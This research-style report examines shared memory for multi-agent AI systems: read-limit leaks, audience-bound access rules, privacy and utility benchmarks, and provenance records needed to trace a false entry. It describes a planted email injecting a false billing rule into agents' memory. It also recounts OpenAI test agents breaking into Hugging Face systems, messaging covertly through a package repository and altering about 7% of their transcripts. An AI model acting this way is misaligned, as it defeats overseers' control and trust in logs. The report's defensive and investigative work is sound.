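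In another experiment, ArgusFleet wrote 200 pairs of conflicting facts to MemClaw. In the 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both entries, it always marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of the 400 writes, mostly because a duplicate filter runs before the check for contradictions. "Harlow pays at 30 days" and "Harlow pays at 60 days" are nearly identical, so the store might reject the correction and keep the old terms. An agent allowed to read the entry would then get the outdated terms. The test's repetitive wording caused some of the rejections, but the researchers couldn't say how many.

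New entries were available almost immediately. In eight timed trials, the first search after each write found the entry, with a median time of 0.83 seconds. The delay occurs during the write instead. In the contradiction experiment, the median write took 1.8 seconds and the slowest 1% took about 19 seconds or more.

The same group built MemClaw and ArgusFleet, so the company was testing its own product. It disclosed a serious fault, which makes the results more believable than a perfect score would have been, but it also chose which routes to test. It ran every test within one tenant, so it didn't test whether one customer can read another's entries. Nobody can now reproduce the lookup fault on the live service.

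Outsiders could do more of this work because MemClaw (2026) released its engine as open source in May and described it as the code it runs in production. The product is now called Caura, according to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

### A label is not automatically a filter

A developer can also cause a leak by assuming that a label restricts reads. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that a field in an entry's metadata does not automatically filter every read. For example, Neo4j's own search for similar messages accepts a session ID but does not use it to limit the results. If support-2 searches with the ID of Harlow's session, it may get messages from another clinic's session, and the developer will see no error.

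One fix is to run the search and then discard the messages the agent shouldn't read. Neo4j advises against this because a search returns a limited number of results, which may not include the relevant ones. It also doesn't enforce the read limit, since any other program with access to the database can skip that step.

User IDs don't restrict every read either, so Neo4j recommends separate databases, each with its own access rights, for customers whose data must stay apart. This is a significant concession to advocates of separate stores, at least for different customers' data, because Neo4j promotes shared memory.

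### The routes a tester should try

Some stores link each entry to the people and organisations it mentions. A search finds entries with text similar to the query, then follows the links to related entries. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) examines what happens when the software checks permissions during the text search but not while following links.

The text search alone leaked nothing. After the software followed links in the graph, 95% of 500 queries on a set of invented business documents returned at least one forbidden item. The figure was 69.5% for emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and 8.5% for companies' annual reports to the US financial regulator. These leaks required no attacker. For example, a support note that mentions Harlow Dental leads to the clinic's record, which leads to a billing note. The clinic's record has no access label because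 entries with different owners refer to it.

Checking permission again at every step eliminated the leaks in all three collections and added almost no delay. Thornton ran these tests on fixed collections of documents, not a live service. The large differences between the collections suggest that the risk depends on how many names different groups share.

Ordinary databases have a similar problem. Baig and colleagues found that a query can filter bookings by hotel and still combine them with unfiltered guest records. In the worst pair of tables, 15.7% of rows pointed to another hotel's record.

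A tester should therefore try at least these routes:

| Route | Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | The code checks the tenant but not the agent | Request another fleet's entry by its ID |
| Search | The code accepts a filter but doesn't apply it | Search for the exact text of a forbidden entry |
| Graph links and database joins | The code checks permission only at the start | Ask about a name that appears in both permitted and forbidden entries |
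| Caches and reused connections | One agent receives results or rights saved for another | Alternate between agents with different rights |
| Summaries | A summary has more readers than its sources | Summarise a restricted entry, then request the summary as an outsider |
| Lists, exports and statistics | Bulk functions use different filters from search | Export everything with a level 1 agent's key |
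| Edits and deletions | The code checks the entry's ID but not its owner | Try to change another agent's entry |

Read limits can fail when software reuses database connections, a risk that is easy to overlook. To save time, software often keeps a connection open and passes it from one request to the next. If the connection still has the previous user's rights, a correct query can return the wrong customer's data. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, which added 638 milliseconds over their network. They suspect that a programmer is likely to undo this precaution to speed up the system.

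Bulk functions need their own tests because developers often have to set their filters separately. Mem0 takes filters on searches, full listings, exports and deletions, and a wildcard in any of these filters broadens what the operation covers. Agno, which makes software for building agents, announced in *Improve multi-tenant safety with user-scoped memory deletions* (2025) that every deletion would now be limited to the given user ID on all the databases it supports, which implies that some previously weren't. MemClaw has a second search function and a function that counts entries by agent, but the paper doesn't list either as tested.

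Agents can also leak memories without using any of these routes. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark of a thousand scenarios that measures leaks through messages between agents, text sent to tools, and shared memory. A store's read rules can't stop billing-3 from including a private note in a message to delivery-2.

### An independent test

People who didn't build the service need to test whether its read limits hold. They would give every agent its own key and try every combination of scope, trust level and route. They should take the list of routes from the code, since the documentation may leave some out.

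A test of read limits should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one, because a broken service that returns nothing would otherwise appear secure. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes its makers' own isolation test, which fails unless the requester can still see its own data. The test's verdict must also depend on the data the service returns. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their checks could never fail because it recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned.

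The testers would then withdraw an agent's permission, move the agent to another fleet and repeat the tests. They would repeat them again after each software release, because a new feature may add a new route to the memories. For comparison, they should also run the same requests against separate stores, where staff can still attach the wrong store or give two agents the same key. Margalit and colleagues did not make this comparison.

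If the shared store leaked no more than the separate ones over several releases, there would be much less reason to doubt that read limits are enforced. If testers kept finding routes that didn't enforce the limits, a firm would do better to keep its sensitive entries in separate stores, even if the vendor fixed each fault within a day. MemClaw's operators fixed theirs that quickly, but the paper doesn't report how long agents had been able to read other fleets' entries before anyone checked.

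## How much useful knowledge is lost by restricting reads?

A memory store can enforce its read limits perfectly and still make its agents less useful. Suppose a billing agent notes that Harlow Dental closes on Fridays. If delivery agents can't read billing notes, one of them may send a van there on a Friday.

People who build these systems disagree about whether restricting reads inevitably hides useful knowledge. Some think any rule that keeps private or harmful entries from an agent also hides some entries it needs, so a firm must decide how much knowledge to give up. Others think most of the loss comes from crude boundaries, such as a separate store for each conversation, and that a more precise rule would lose very little.

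### Memories that keep their audience

Sibo Liu, an independent researcher who studies personal assistants that talk to many people on their owner's behalf, states the second view most clearly. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) argues that both of the usual boundaries are in the wrong place. If each conversation has its own store, Bob can't ask in private about something he heard in a group chat. If the software tags entries with Bob's name, it can't distinguish what he heard in the group from what he said in confidence.

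Liu's alternative is to label each entry with its audience, meaning everyone who was present when the agent recorded it. The owner belongs to every audience. Before each call to the model, the software identifies the people who will see the reply, and an entry *m* may enter the context of conversation *C* only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

where V(C) is the set of current viewers and Aud(m) is the entry's audience. In other words, everybody now present must have been there when the agent learned the fact. A viewer can also be another agent.

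Suppose Alice, Bob and the owner agree in a group chat to move a dinner to eight o'clock. Alice then tells the assistant privately that she is changing jobs. The memory store also holds the restaurant's address as a public entry.

| Entry | Group chat with Alice and Bob | Private chat with Bob | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner is at eight | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Alice is changing jobs | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
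| The restaurant's address | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

The assistant can use all three when it is alone with the owner. If the software can't establish who is present, it uses only public entries.

Summaries need further rules, which Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, sets out:

- If the sources can stay separate, the software writes one summary for each audience.
- If they can't, only people in every source's audience may see the summary. A summary of the dinner plan and Alice's news would be open to Alice and the owner.
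- Somebody with authority can grant one specific entry to one additional audience.
- If the software can't identify all the sources, or could reach one of them only through a grant, it discards the summary or puts it in quarantine.

The third rule can keep an entry out of a group chat even when each member is allowed to see it. Suppose the owner gives Bob access to Alice's news. The entry now has two permitted audiences, {owner, Alice} and {owner, Bob}, and the software checks each separately. It can mention the news to Bob in private but not in a group chat with the owner, Alice and Bob, because neither set contains all three people.

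The basic rule also excludes facts that everyone present already knows. If Alice and Bob each tell the assistant the same fact in private, it can't use either entry when they are together. Liu accepts this because software that tried to recognise shared knowledge would have to interpret the entries, and might reveal something by mistake. The system in the workshop paper loses knowledge in another way. Its graph database summarises facts about a person from several conversations without recording which conversation each fact came from, so the software withholds the whole summary from everyone except the owner.

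The rule suits a company's agents less well than a personal assistant. Whether a friend was present is a reasonable guide to what they may hear, but a new colleague usually needs to know things that happened before they arrived. If the dental supplier counted each running copy of an agent as a participant, a fifth billing instance would start with only public entries, as it would under separate stores. The firm would have to give it access to the old notes or treat all the billing copies as one participant.

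### Recall in ten thousand invented histories

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. The main measure was Recall@5, the share of relevant entries that appear in the first five search results, counting only entries the current viewers were allowed to see. If two such entries are needed to answer a question and the first five results include one of them, Recall@5 is 0.5.

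Each history included up to eight distractors, entries that state the same kind of fact about someone else. All the methods used the same keyword search. The recall figures below are for histories with eight distractors.

| Method | Recall@5 | Contexts containing a forbidden entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted search | 0.674 | 82,266 of 100,000 |
| A separate store for each session | 0.740 | 0 of 60,000 |
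| Search first, then remove forbidden entries | 0.972 | 0 of 60,000 |
| A list of permitted entries for each participant | 0.972 | 0 of 60,000 |
| Liu's two audience-bound stores | 0.972 | 0 of 200,000 |

The zeros confirm that the code follows the rule. Surprisingly, restricting the search also raised recall by 0.30, because an agent reads only five results. When somebody asks about Bob's appointment, entries about eight other people's appointments look very similar and can fill all five places. On one type of question, unrestricted recall fell from 0.974 with no distractors to 0.616 with eight, while recall with the audience-bound stores stayed at 0.974.

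Returning more results would have fixed the unrestricted search, which found everything with 18 entries. The audience-bound stores needed ten. The session stores never got above 0.750 however many entries they returned, because the missing entries were in other stores. This is good evidence that a boundary around each conversation loses knowledge that a more exact boundary would keep.

The exact rule may still withhold useful knowledge. Recall@5 measures how well a search finds permitted entries, not whether the permissions are too narrow for the work. If Alice's private news would have helped the assistant answer Bob, its absence doesn't lower the score, because Bob had no right to it.

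The gain also depends on distractors, meaning other people's entries that compete with the right ones. Liu ran the same methods on 2,549 questions from three public collections without such distractors. All the methods had identical recall, so restricting the search neither helped nor hurt.

Liu predicted that the rule would reduce answers that attributed one person's fact to another, but the results didn't confirm this. Unrestricted search produced 7 such answers out of 9,984, and the audience-bound stores produced none in nearly 20,000. The planned statistical test couldn't have confirmed a difference smaller than about 17 in 10,000, so the comparison is inconclusive. The low error counts do suggest that a capable model seldom confuses people, even when it has read entries it shouldn't have. AI models judged these answers, and no independent human checked the judgments.

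### Filtering before or after ranking

Liu's test gave the same results whether the software removed forbidden entries before or after ranking. When filtering after ranking, the software fetched the 20 best matches and then dropped those the viewers couldn't see. The test had only eight distractors, so enough permitted entries always remained.

In a larger store, the 20 candidates can include too few that the agent is allowed to read. If an agent may read a share *p* of all entries, and permission is unrelated to relevance, then about p × N of the top N candidates survive the filter. If delivery agents may read a tenth of the dental firm's notes, about two of 20 candidates would survive, and the software would need to fetch about 50 to end up with five. For a question about Harlow it might need many more, since the closest matches could all be billing notes.

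*flexvec* (2026) reports a real case of filtering after a search, although the filter was for message type, not permission. An agent searched 240,000 pieces of text for one type, which made up 3,961 of them. The software took the 200 closest matches and then applied the filter, which left one result. A random 200 would have included about three. The search gave no error, so the agent had no sign that it had missed anything. Filtering first made all 3,961 available for ranking.

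Filtering first is harder with the indexes that large databases use. A search of such an index saves time by examining only part of the collection, but most of the entries it examines may be ones the agent can't read. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that filtering afterwards is often fast but may return fewer results than the agent requested. Apart from search depth, the main influence on recall in *HONEYBEE*'s (2025) model of such searches is the share of documents that a user may read.

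Giving each role its own index avoids the problem, but the database then stores a separate copy of each entry for every role that can read it, according to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026). The same paper finds that a single shared index is more efficient when a role is allowed to read most of the collection. The dental firm would write about 60,000 notes in 250 working days, which is probably few enough to compare a question with every permitted note instead of using an approximate index.

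### When nobody is sure who is present

Liu's guarantee assumes that the software identifies people correctly. Email services, chat systems and phone networks each supply their own identifiers, and a component called an identity resolver matches them to people. If the resolver mistakes Bob's number for Alice's, the software will apply the rule correctly, but to the wrong person.

In a small experiment, Liu compared four policies to measure how much useful knowledge is lost through caution when the evidence about identity is missing, stale, forged or contradictory. The comparison was of how the policies performed before anyone had corrected the fault.

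| Policy | Forbidden entries exposed | Permitted entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as if the identity were right | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Use only public entries | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Quarantine new entries until the identity is settled | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Let only the owner see them until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

Here privacy does reduce the knowledge available. The three safe policies temporarily lost between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the permitted entries, but every decision was right once the identities were settled. The cases were chosen to contain faults, so they don't show how often an assistant would encounter one.

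Liu also built the rules into an existing assistant's memory and asked it 210 questions. An AI review marked 195 answers correct. The assistant declined to answer the other 15 questions when it should have answered them. All 15 came from three difficult scenarios, which involved an approved grant, overlapping audiences, and a summary with several sources.

### GateMem's hospitals, offices, campuses and households

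The argument that a trade-off is unavoidable rests on tests of whole systems. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 91 long stories, written with help from a language model, about assistants shared by many people in hospitals, offices, universities and households. A typical story has about 13 people and 223 turns, during which facts change, people gain or lose permission, and somebody asks the assistant to forget something.

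At 2,218 points in these stories, a known person asks the assistant a question. The researchers computed three rates:

- Utility, *U*, is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers completely.
- The access violation rate, *A*, is the share of improper requests where it reveals protected information or fails to refuse or redact.
- The forgetting failure rate, *F*, is the share of questions about deleted information where it reveals or confirms the information, or fails to respond that it has no such memory.

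The combined score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), so an assistant that either refuses everything or leaks everything scores zero. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments closely matched human judgments on a sample.

Many of the improper requests are subtle. In one, a patient's relative asks whether a chart is for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. One system labelled its reply as redacted but still confirmed which chart it was.

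The researchers tried seven memory methods with six models. These are the results for four of the methods with GPT-5.4, in per cent.

| Setting and method | Utility | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: whole history in the prompt | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| Medical: plain search | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Medical: search with access policy | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
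| Medical: Mem0 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 5.6 | 25.8 |
| Office: whole history in the prompt | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Office: plain search | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Office: search with access policy | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |
| Office: Mem0 | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 28.8 |

No method did consistently well on all three measures. The 80.1 in the first row was the highest combined score in the study. With the whole history in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, gave useful answers to 88.3% of legitimate office questions, but it leaked information or failed to refuse on 69.0% of improper ones.

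In the medical stories, adding the access policy to the search cut violations by more than half but also cut utility from 64.8% to 37.1%. In one medical example, the assistant told a pharmacist that she had no access to a medication list she was entitled to see. Utility also fell by 10.6 points in the university stories and 12 in the household ones. These losses seem to match the first view's prediction.

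The office results don't fit that view, because the same policy reduced violations by ten points there while utility rose slightly. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, utility in the office rose by seven points. In the medical stories, Mem0 with GPT-5.4 lost about as much utility as the access policy did, yet had more violations than plain search. A system can evidently lose a lot of useful knowledge without becoming more private, so privacy protection can't explain all the losses in GateMem.

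Putting the whole history in the prompt scored best in most settings, but it works only while the history is short. The dental firm's agents write more notes in a day than a typical GateMem story has turns.

### Why the two studies disagree

Liu counts a leak whenever a forbidden entry enters the model's context, whatever the model then writes. In GateMem, Ren and colleagues score the reply instead. An assistant with the whole history in its prompt, including every secret, therefore fails Liu's measure before it answers but passes GateMem's if its reply doesn't reveal those secrets.

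Liu's stores and GateMem's policy-aware search also differ in how they decide what can be read. In Liu's stores, code excludes the entry, and the model plays no part in the decision. GateMem's search adds information about the requester and the rules, but it still relies partly on the model to apply them. A model can misread the rules and reveal a diagnosis it should withhold, or turn away a pharmacist who should have access.

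The most important difference, however, is that every entry in Liu's histories is labeled with its correct audience. In GateMem, people change permissions in ordinary conversation, and someone may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the reason for it. Software would have to turn these permissions into labels before a rule like Liu's could work. Liu tried to use GateMem's 2,218 questions but found that none had the necessary audience labels, so nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same data.

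The results are therefore compatible. Enforcing correct labels seems to lose few permitted entries and can improve the search. But software that has to infer who may know what makes mistakes, and guarding against them hides useful knowledge. The dental firm's situation is closer to Liu's for rules such as "only billing agents may read the accounts mailbox", and closer to GateMem's when Harlow's owner asks an agent not to tell the receptionist about a debt.

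### What isolation costs agents that do similar work

Neither study measured what four billing agents lose if they can't read one another's notes. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It describes a system that gives each user an agent with its own memory. The agents share lessons about how to do a task but keep each user's preferences private.

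In one test, agents working for 20 simulated users chose the next step on recorded web pages. Each agent was tested on sites that it had no experience of but other agents did. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the agents chose correctly 36.9% of the time without memory, 43.1% with their own memories, and 47.2% when they also had shared lessons. Limiting agents to their own memories therefore lost about 40% of the total benefit of memory.

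The loss shrank when the researchers spread the experience so that an agent's own memory covered more of the relevant sites. With about half of those sites covered, sharing added 1.3 percentage points instead of 4.1, and with almost complete coverage it added nothing. This suggests that the dental firm could easily reduce the loss by sending all of Harlow's cases to the same billing instance. Keeping separate stores would then lose little useful knowledge until that instance was busy or shut down.

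Sharing more didn't always help. When agents could also see other users' preferences, average task success with Qwen on a set of delivery, shopping and travel tasks fell from 29.1% to 25.9%. Each preference was labeled with its user, and the agents were told not to apply it to anyone else, but some did. Poor sources also lowered success more when agents shared lessons. Replacing human demonstrations with agents' own attempts reduced success on the web pages by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 without.

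These tests concern lessons about how to do something. The dental firm's notes are mostly facts about particular clinics, and billing-1 could not learn from working with other clinics that Harlow pays after sixty days. Isolation may well do more harm when the notes contain facts like that.

Other results are harder to apply. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their experience reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed about 500. But the ten agents seem to have worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so each could learn from others' attempts at the same question. *Learning to Share* (2026) reports that selective sharing between teams of agents saved an average of 8.4 minutes per task over teams with no memory. Like GitHub's trials with Copilot, this comparison doesn't separate the value of sharing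 from the value of having any memory.

Memory systems may also help agents less than their makers assume. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a benchmark of coding agents on real projects in which 11 of 12 combinations with a memory system did no better than having none. If agents gain nothing from memory in some kind of work, isolating their memories there loses nothing useful.

### An experiment with real billing cases

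The dental firm could measure the loss. It would remove personal details from a year of past billing cases and have four billing instances work through them in date order under four arrangements: no memory, a store for each instance, one store for all four, and one store for all twelve of the firm's agents with read rules that apply before ranking. The model, instructions and number of retrieved notes would stay the same.

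Each arrangement would run twice, once with cases assigned to instances at random and once with each clinic's cases always sent to the same instance. If separate stores did badly only with random assignment, the firm could keep the stores separate and change how it assigns cases.

Reviewers who didn't know which arrangement produced each result would judge whether the case ended properly. They would also count repeated lookups and wrongly sent reminders, and measure how long each case took. For every failure under separate stores, they would check whether another agent had a note that would have prevented it, to distinguish knowledge lost through isolation from knowledge that no agent had. The software would save each context before the model read it, so the same test could also count entries the agent wasn't allowed to read, as Liu did.

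A known proportion of the notes should be deliberately false, to measure how much a good note helps each reader and how much a bad one harms it. The earlier calculation of an entry's reach relied on assumed values for both.

The experiment would need about 1,800 cases under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%. The firm would also have to repeat the whole sequence several times with different assignments, because one note in January can affect dozens of later cases. Past cases can't show how a clinic would have replied to a different email from the agent, so the firm could follow up with a live trial that assigned each clinic to one arrangement.

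Researchers could run a public version on *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems for coding agents on the histories of real software projects and records which tasks memory improves and which it makes worse. They could divide each project's tasks among several copies of one agent and vary only which copies can read one another's notes.

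## What investigators need to trace a memory to its writer

The dental firm's head of accounts notices that Harlow Dental's latest invoice is 20% too low. The firm offers no such discount, so an agent has probably saved a false billing rule to the shared memory. She needs to find the rule, learn where it came from and undo its effects, and each of these tasks requires a different record.

| Question | Record that answers it | What should supply it |
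|---|---|---|
| Which instance wrote the entry? | Instance, agent type and credential | The platform, from the credential |
| Under which model and instructions? | Model version and configuration version | The software that starts the instance |
| During which piece of work? | Run and session | The software that starts the session |
| When? | Time of writing | The store's own clock |
| From what outside source? | ID or fingerprint of the email, page or file | The software that fetched it |
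| From which earlier entries? | Parents | The software that fills the agent's context |
| Who read it? | Read log | The software that fills the agent's context |
| What did the readers do next? | Tool calls with the same session ID | The software that carries out tool calls |
| What must the firm remove? | Parent links, followed forwards | The store |

Many firms log only tool calls, which can look harmless. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that obeys a hostile instruction hidden in text it had to summarise. The agent uses its normal permissions at every step, so every call in its logs looks ordinary. An investigator would need the source field to connect those calls to the hostile text.

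### What published designs record

AMFS's *Provenance*, the documentation for a memory library, lists four fields for every entry: the agent's ID, the session, the time of writing and cross-references to related entries. The comparison below includes AMFS and four designs from earlier sections.

| Design | Writer | Session | Outside source | Earlier entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMFS | Agent ID | Session ID | Not listed | Free-form cross-references |
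| MemLineage | User, agent, tool or outside source | Not listed | Fingerprint of the original data | Parent IDs with weights |
| Collaborative Memory | User and agents | Not listed | Resources the agents opened | Not listed |
| MAP-Graph | Owner agent | Not listed | Reference to the source | References to parents |
| GitHub Copilot's example record | Not listed | Not listed | Cited lines of code | Not listed |

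None of these lists includes the version of the model or its instructions. MemLineage's fingerprint of the prompt comes closest, since it can confirm which instructions an agent had if somebody kept a copy. AMFS's cross-references are also weaker than parent links because they are tags that a developer or agent chooses, and they may point to a related topic instead of the entry that the new one came from.

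The writer's name in AMFS is easy to change. When an agent connects through AMFS's server from Anthropic's Claude Code, it gets an ID such as claude-code/maria, which combines the program's name and the user's. Four copies running under Maria's account would share that ID and differ only in their session IDs. Anybody who can change an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) can replace the ID with any other name.

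That name also affects how much other software relies on the entry, because AMFS ranks entries partly by how the writer's ID begins. AMFS treats an agent as production if its ID starts with "prod/" and as development if it starts with "test/", so a test agent could raise the rank of its entries by changing its ID. AMFS gives programs it doesn't recognise a default ID that starts with "agent/", which also counts as production.

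PPMF's rule that the agent sets only the content is the safest here. But an agent may know that it relied on an entry the platform missed, so it's useful to let the agent add parents. It shouldn't be able to edit the logs or remove parents that the platform observed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish how software produced these records from how well the records are protected against changes. Software can, for example, capture a link as it happens or infer it later. Among the 71 works they surveyed, they found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering. They chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting papers, so they may have missed some.

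### What a read log has to contain

A read log needs one line for each time an agent receives an entry, with the agent's instance and session, the entry's ID and version, and the time. The version matters because entries change. If billing-1 corrects a note on Friday, investigators can't tell from the entry's ID alone whether support-2 read the old text or the new.

The firm also has to decide what counts as a read. A search may find twenty entries, but the software places only five of them in the agent's context. If the log lists all twenty, the investigator will suspect agents that never received the entry in question. If it lists only the searches that agents request, it will miss entries that the software inserts automatically. Logging therefore works best at the step that puts text into the context. Exports and staff dashboards bypass that step, so they need separate logging.

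Refused requests are also worth logging. If delivery-2 asks for twenty billing notes that it isn't allowed to read, nothing has leaked, but somebody should find out why.

### A false rule, traced back and forwards

Suppose the firm kept all these records. Two entries turn out to matter:

| | Entry 81 | Entry 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Clinics that pay by bank transfer get 20% off." | "This week: Harlow pays at 60 days. Transfers get 20% off." |
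| Instance and type | billing-3, billing agent | billing-1, billing agent |
| Model and configuration | Model A, instructions version 8 | Model A, instructions version 7 |
| Run and session | Run 40, session 512 | Run 33, session 547 |
| Credential | billing-3's own | billing-1's own |
| Store's time | Monday 10:42 | Wednesday 09:15 |
| Outside source | Email 2207 | None |
| Parents | None | Entries 60 and 81 |

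The read log, matched with the tool calls from each session, shows five reads:

| Time | Reader and session | Entry | What the session did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 11:20 | billing-4, 531 | 81 | Sent one invoice with the discount |
| Wednesday 09:10 | billing-1, 547 | 60 and 81 | Wrote entry 94 |
| Wednesday 14:05 | support-2, 560 | 94 | Emailed a clinic about the discount |
| Thursday 10:00 | delivery-1, 574 | 94 | Arranged a shipment |
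| Thursday 16:30 | billing-2, 588 | 94 | Sent six invoices with the discount, one of them to Harlow |

The head of accounts starts with Harlow's invoice. Billing-2 sent it in session 588, after reading entry 94, a weekly digest that mentions the discount. The digest has two parent entries, the genuine note about sixty days (entry 60) and the false rule (entry 81). Billing-3 wrote the false rule in session 512, from email 2207. That email carries the name of the head of accounts but came from an address outside the firm.

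She then looks up everything else Billing-3 wrote in session 512 and finds a second entry from the same email. This entry contained an instruction for agents to send payment questions to a new address, and she wouldn't have found it by examining invoices.

She traces entry 81 forward to its readers, to the digest and to the digest's readers. Five instances received the rule. She has seven invoices to correct and one clinic to write to. Delivery-1 had the digest in its context, but its shipment had nothing to do with discounts. The firm has to remove entries 81 and 94 and the entry with the new address. It should also end any of these sessions still open, since their contexts still contain the text.

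### The same case with one field missing

If the firm had failed to keep one of these records, the head of accounts would have lost a different answer each time.

| Missing record | What she could no longer establish | What she could try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Which of the four billing copies wrote entry 81 | Look up session 512 in the platform's records |
| Model and configuration version | Whether billing-3's instructions led it to save the rule | Ask the developers what each copy was running on Monday |
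| Run and session | What else billing-3 wrote while it was handling the email | Check everything billing-3 wrote that day |
| Credential | Whether billing-3 wrote the entry or another agent used its name | Compare the entry with billing-3's saved contexts |
| Store's time | Whether entry 81 existed when billing-4 sent its invoice | Infer the order from other systems |
| Outside source | Whether billing-3 copied the rule or made it up | Search the mailbox for similar wording |
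| Parents | That the digest took the discount from entry 81 | Search the store for text about discounts |
| Read log | Which instances received the rule | Review what all twelve have done since Monday |

Investigators can infer some missing records from others. The session usually identifies the instance, and the parents of entry 94 show that billing-1 must have received entry 81 even without a read log. But investigators can't rebuild the full read log from the entries, because support-2 and delivery-1 wrote no entries after they read the digest, and nothing in the store would show that they had seen it.

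Knowing which configuration version an agent was running helps investigators choose the right fix. Suppose the firm changed the billing agents' instructions on Sunday night, and version 8 told them to save any new pricing rule they found in the accounts mailbox. Billing-3 restarted with version 8, while billing-1 was still running version 7. An investigator who didn't know this might replace billing-3 with a fresh copy instead of correcting the instructions, and the copy would save the next false rule in the same way.

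Parent links help only if they are right, which MemClaw's test with ready-made links couldn't show.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged messages through a package repository, a server that supplied them with software. Nobody had designed the repository as a memory for agents, so it had few of the records an investigator needs.

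According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents shared one credential for the repository by design, so investigators can't use it to tell those agents apart. Agents were already leaving messages in the repository in May. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the attack's main message board appeared on 8 July, so the credential can't be the only reason those later messages were hard to attribute.

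In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how outsiders reconstructed who wrote what. Its team had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

The agents chose their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and a second agent with the same task also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE. METR first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a large project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. A reader who makes that mistake will take one agent's instructions for part of a project plan.

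The first keys for signing messages appeared on the morning of 13 July, and nineteen agent names had published keys by the end of that day. METR's counts add up to 429 signed messages, fewer than one in a hundred messages. These signatures can show that the same key signed two messages, but not which running copy held the key, because the agents issued the keys themselves.

To find a message's writer, METR had to search the transcripts for the action that created it. Its success depended heavily on having enough transcripts. In an early set of about 285, METR found the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and a more detailed search by OpenAI raised this to 6. With about 1,300 transcripts, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action. It identified a likely writer for six more and found none for the last.

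Some of the gaps came from restarts that had erased part of an agent's history. One agent found messages under its own name that it didn't remember sending, so asking it wouldn't have established whether it wrote them.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. It tested this method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and predicting it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy in stretches with few of them. An error of hours could make an agent that copied an idea appear to have written it first.

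METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The firm should therefore keep its logs where no agent can write to them.

The work took six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR's team couldn't read so much text, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR didn't notice them lying but isn't confident that it would have caught them. Much of this searching would have been unnecessary if the repository had recorded an authenticated writer and a time for each message.

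### When only a copy of the store survives

An investigator may not even have transcripts. Suppose an intruder copies the dental firm's store, wipes the logs and changes the recorded writer of entry 81 from billing-3 to billing-1. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for this situation, which hides evidence of the writer in the choices that software makes when it stores a memory.

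Software can often store the same information in several acceptable ways. It may have a choice of which old entry to update, which related entry to link to, or how to phrase a fact. At each such choice, MemMark does four things:

1. It asks the model for several acceptable options, four by default, and a weight for each. For Harlow's payment terms, these might include "Harlow pays after 60 days" with a weight of 0.5 and "Harlow's terms are 60 days" with 0.3.
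2. It combines a secret key, K, with the context of the decision, ctx, to produce a number that looks random to anyone without the key: nonce = PRF(K, ctx).
3. It uses the number to select an option, so that the selections together spell out a hidden message of 40 bits.
4. It stores a hash of the options, weights and selection, and keeps the data needed to check the selection inside the memory record.

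Averaged over many decisions, each option comes up as often as its weight implies:

Pr(selection = c) = π(c)

where π(c) is the weight of option *c*. The watermark should therefore leave the memory much as it would have been anyway. The weights are the model's own estimates of what it would have done, and the proof takes them as given.

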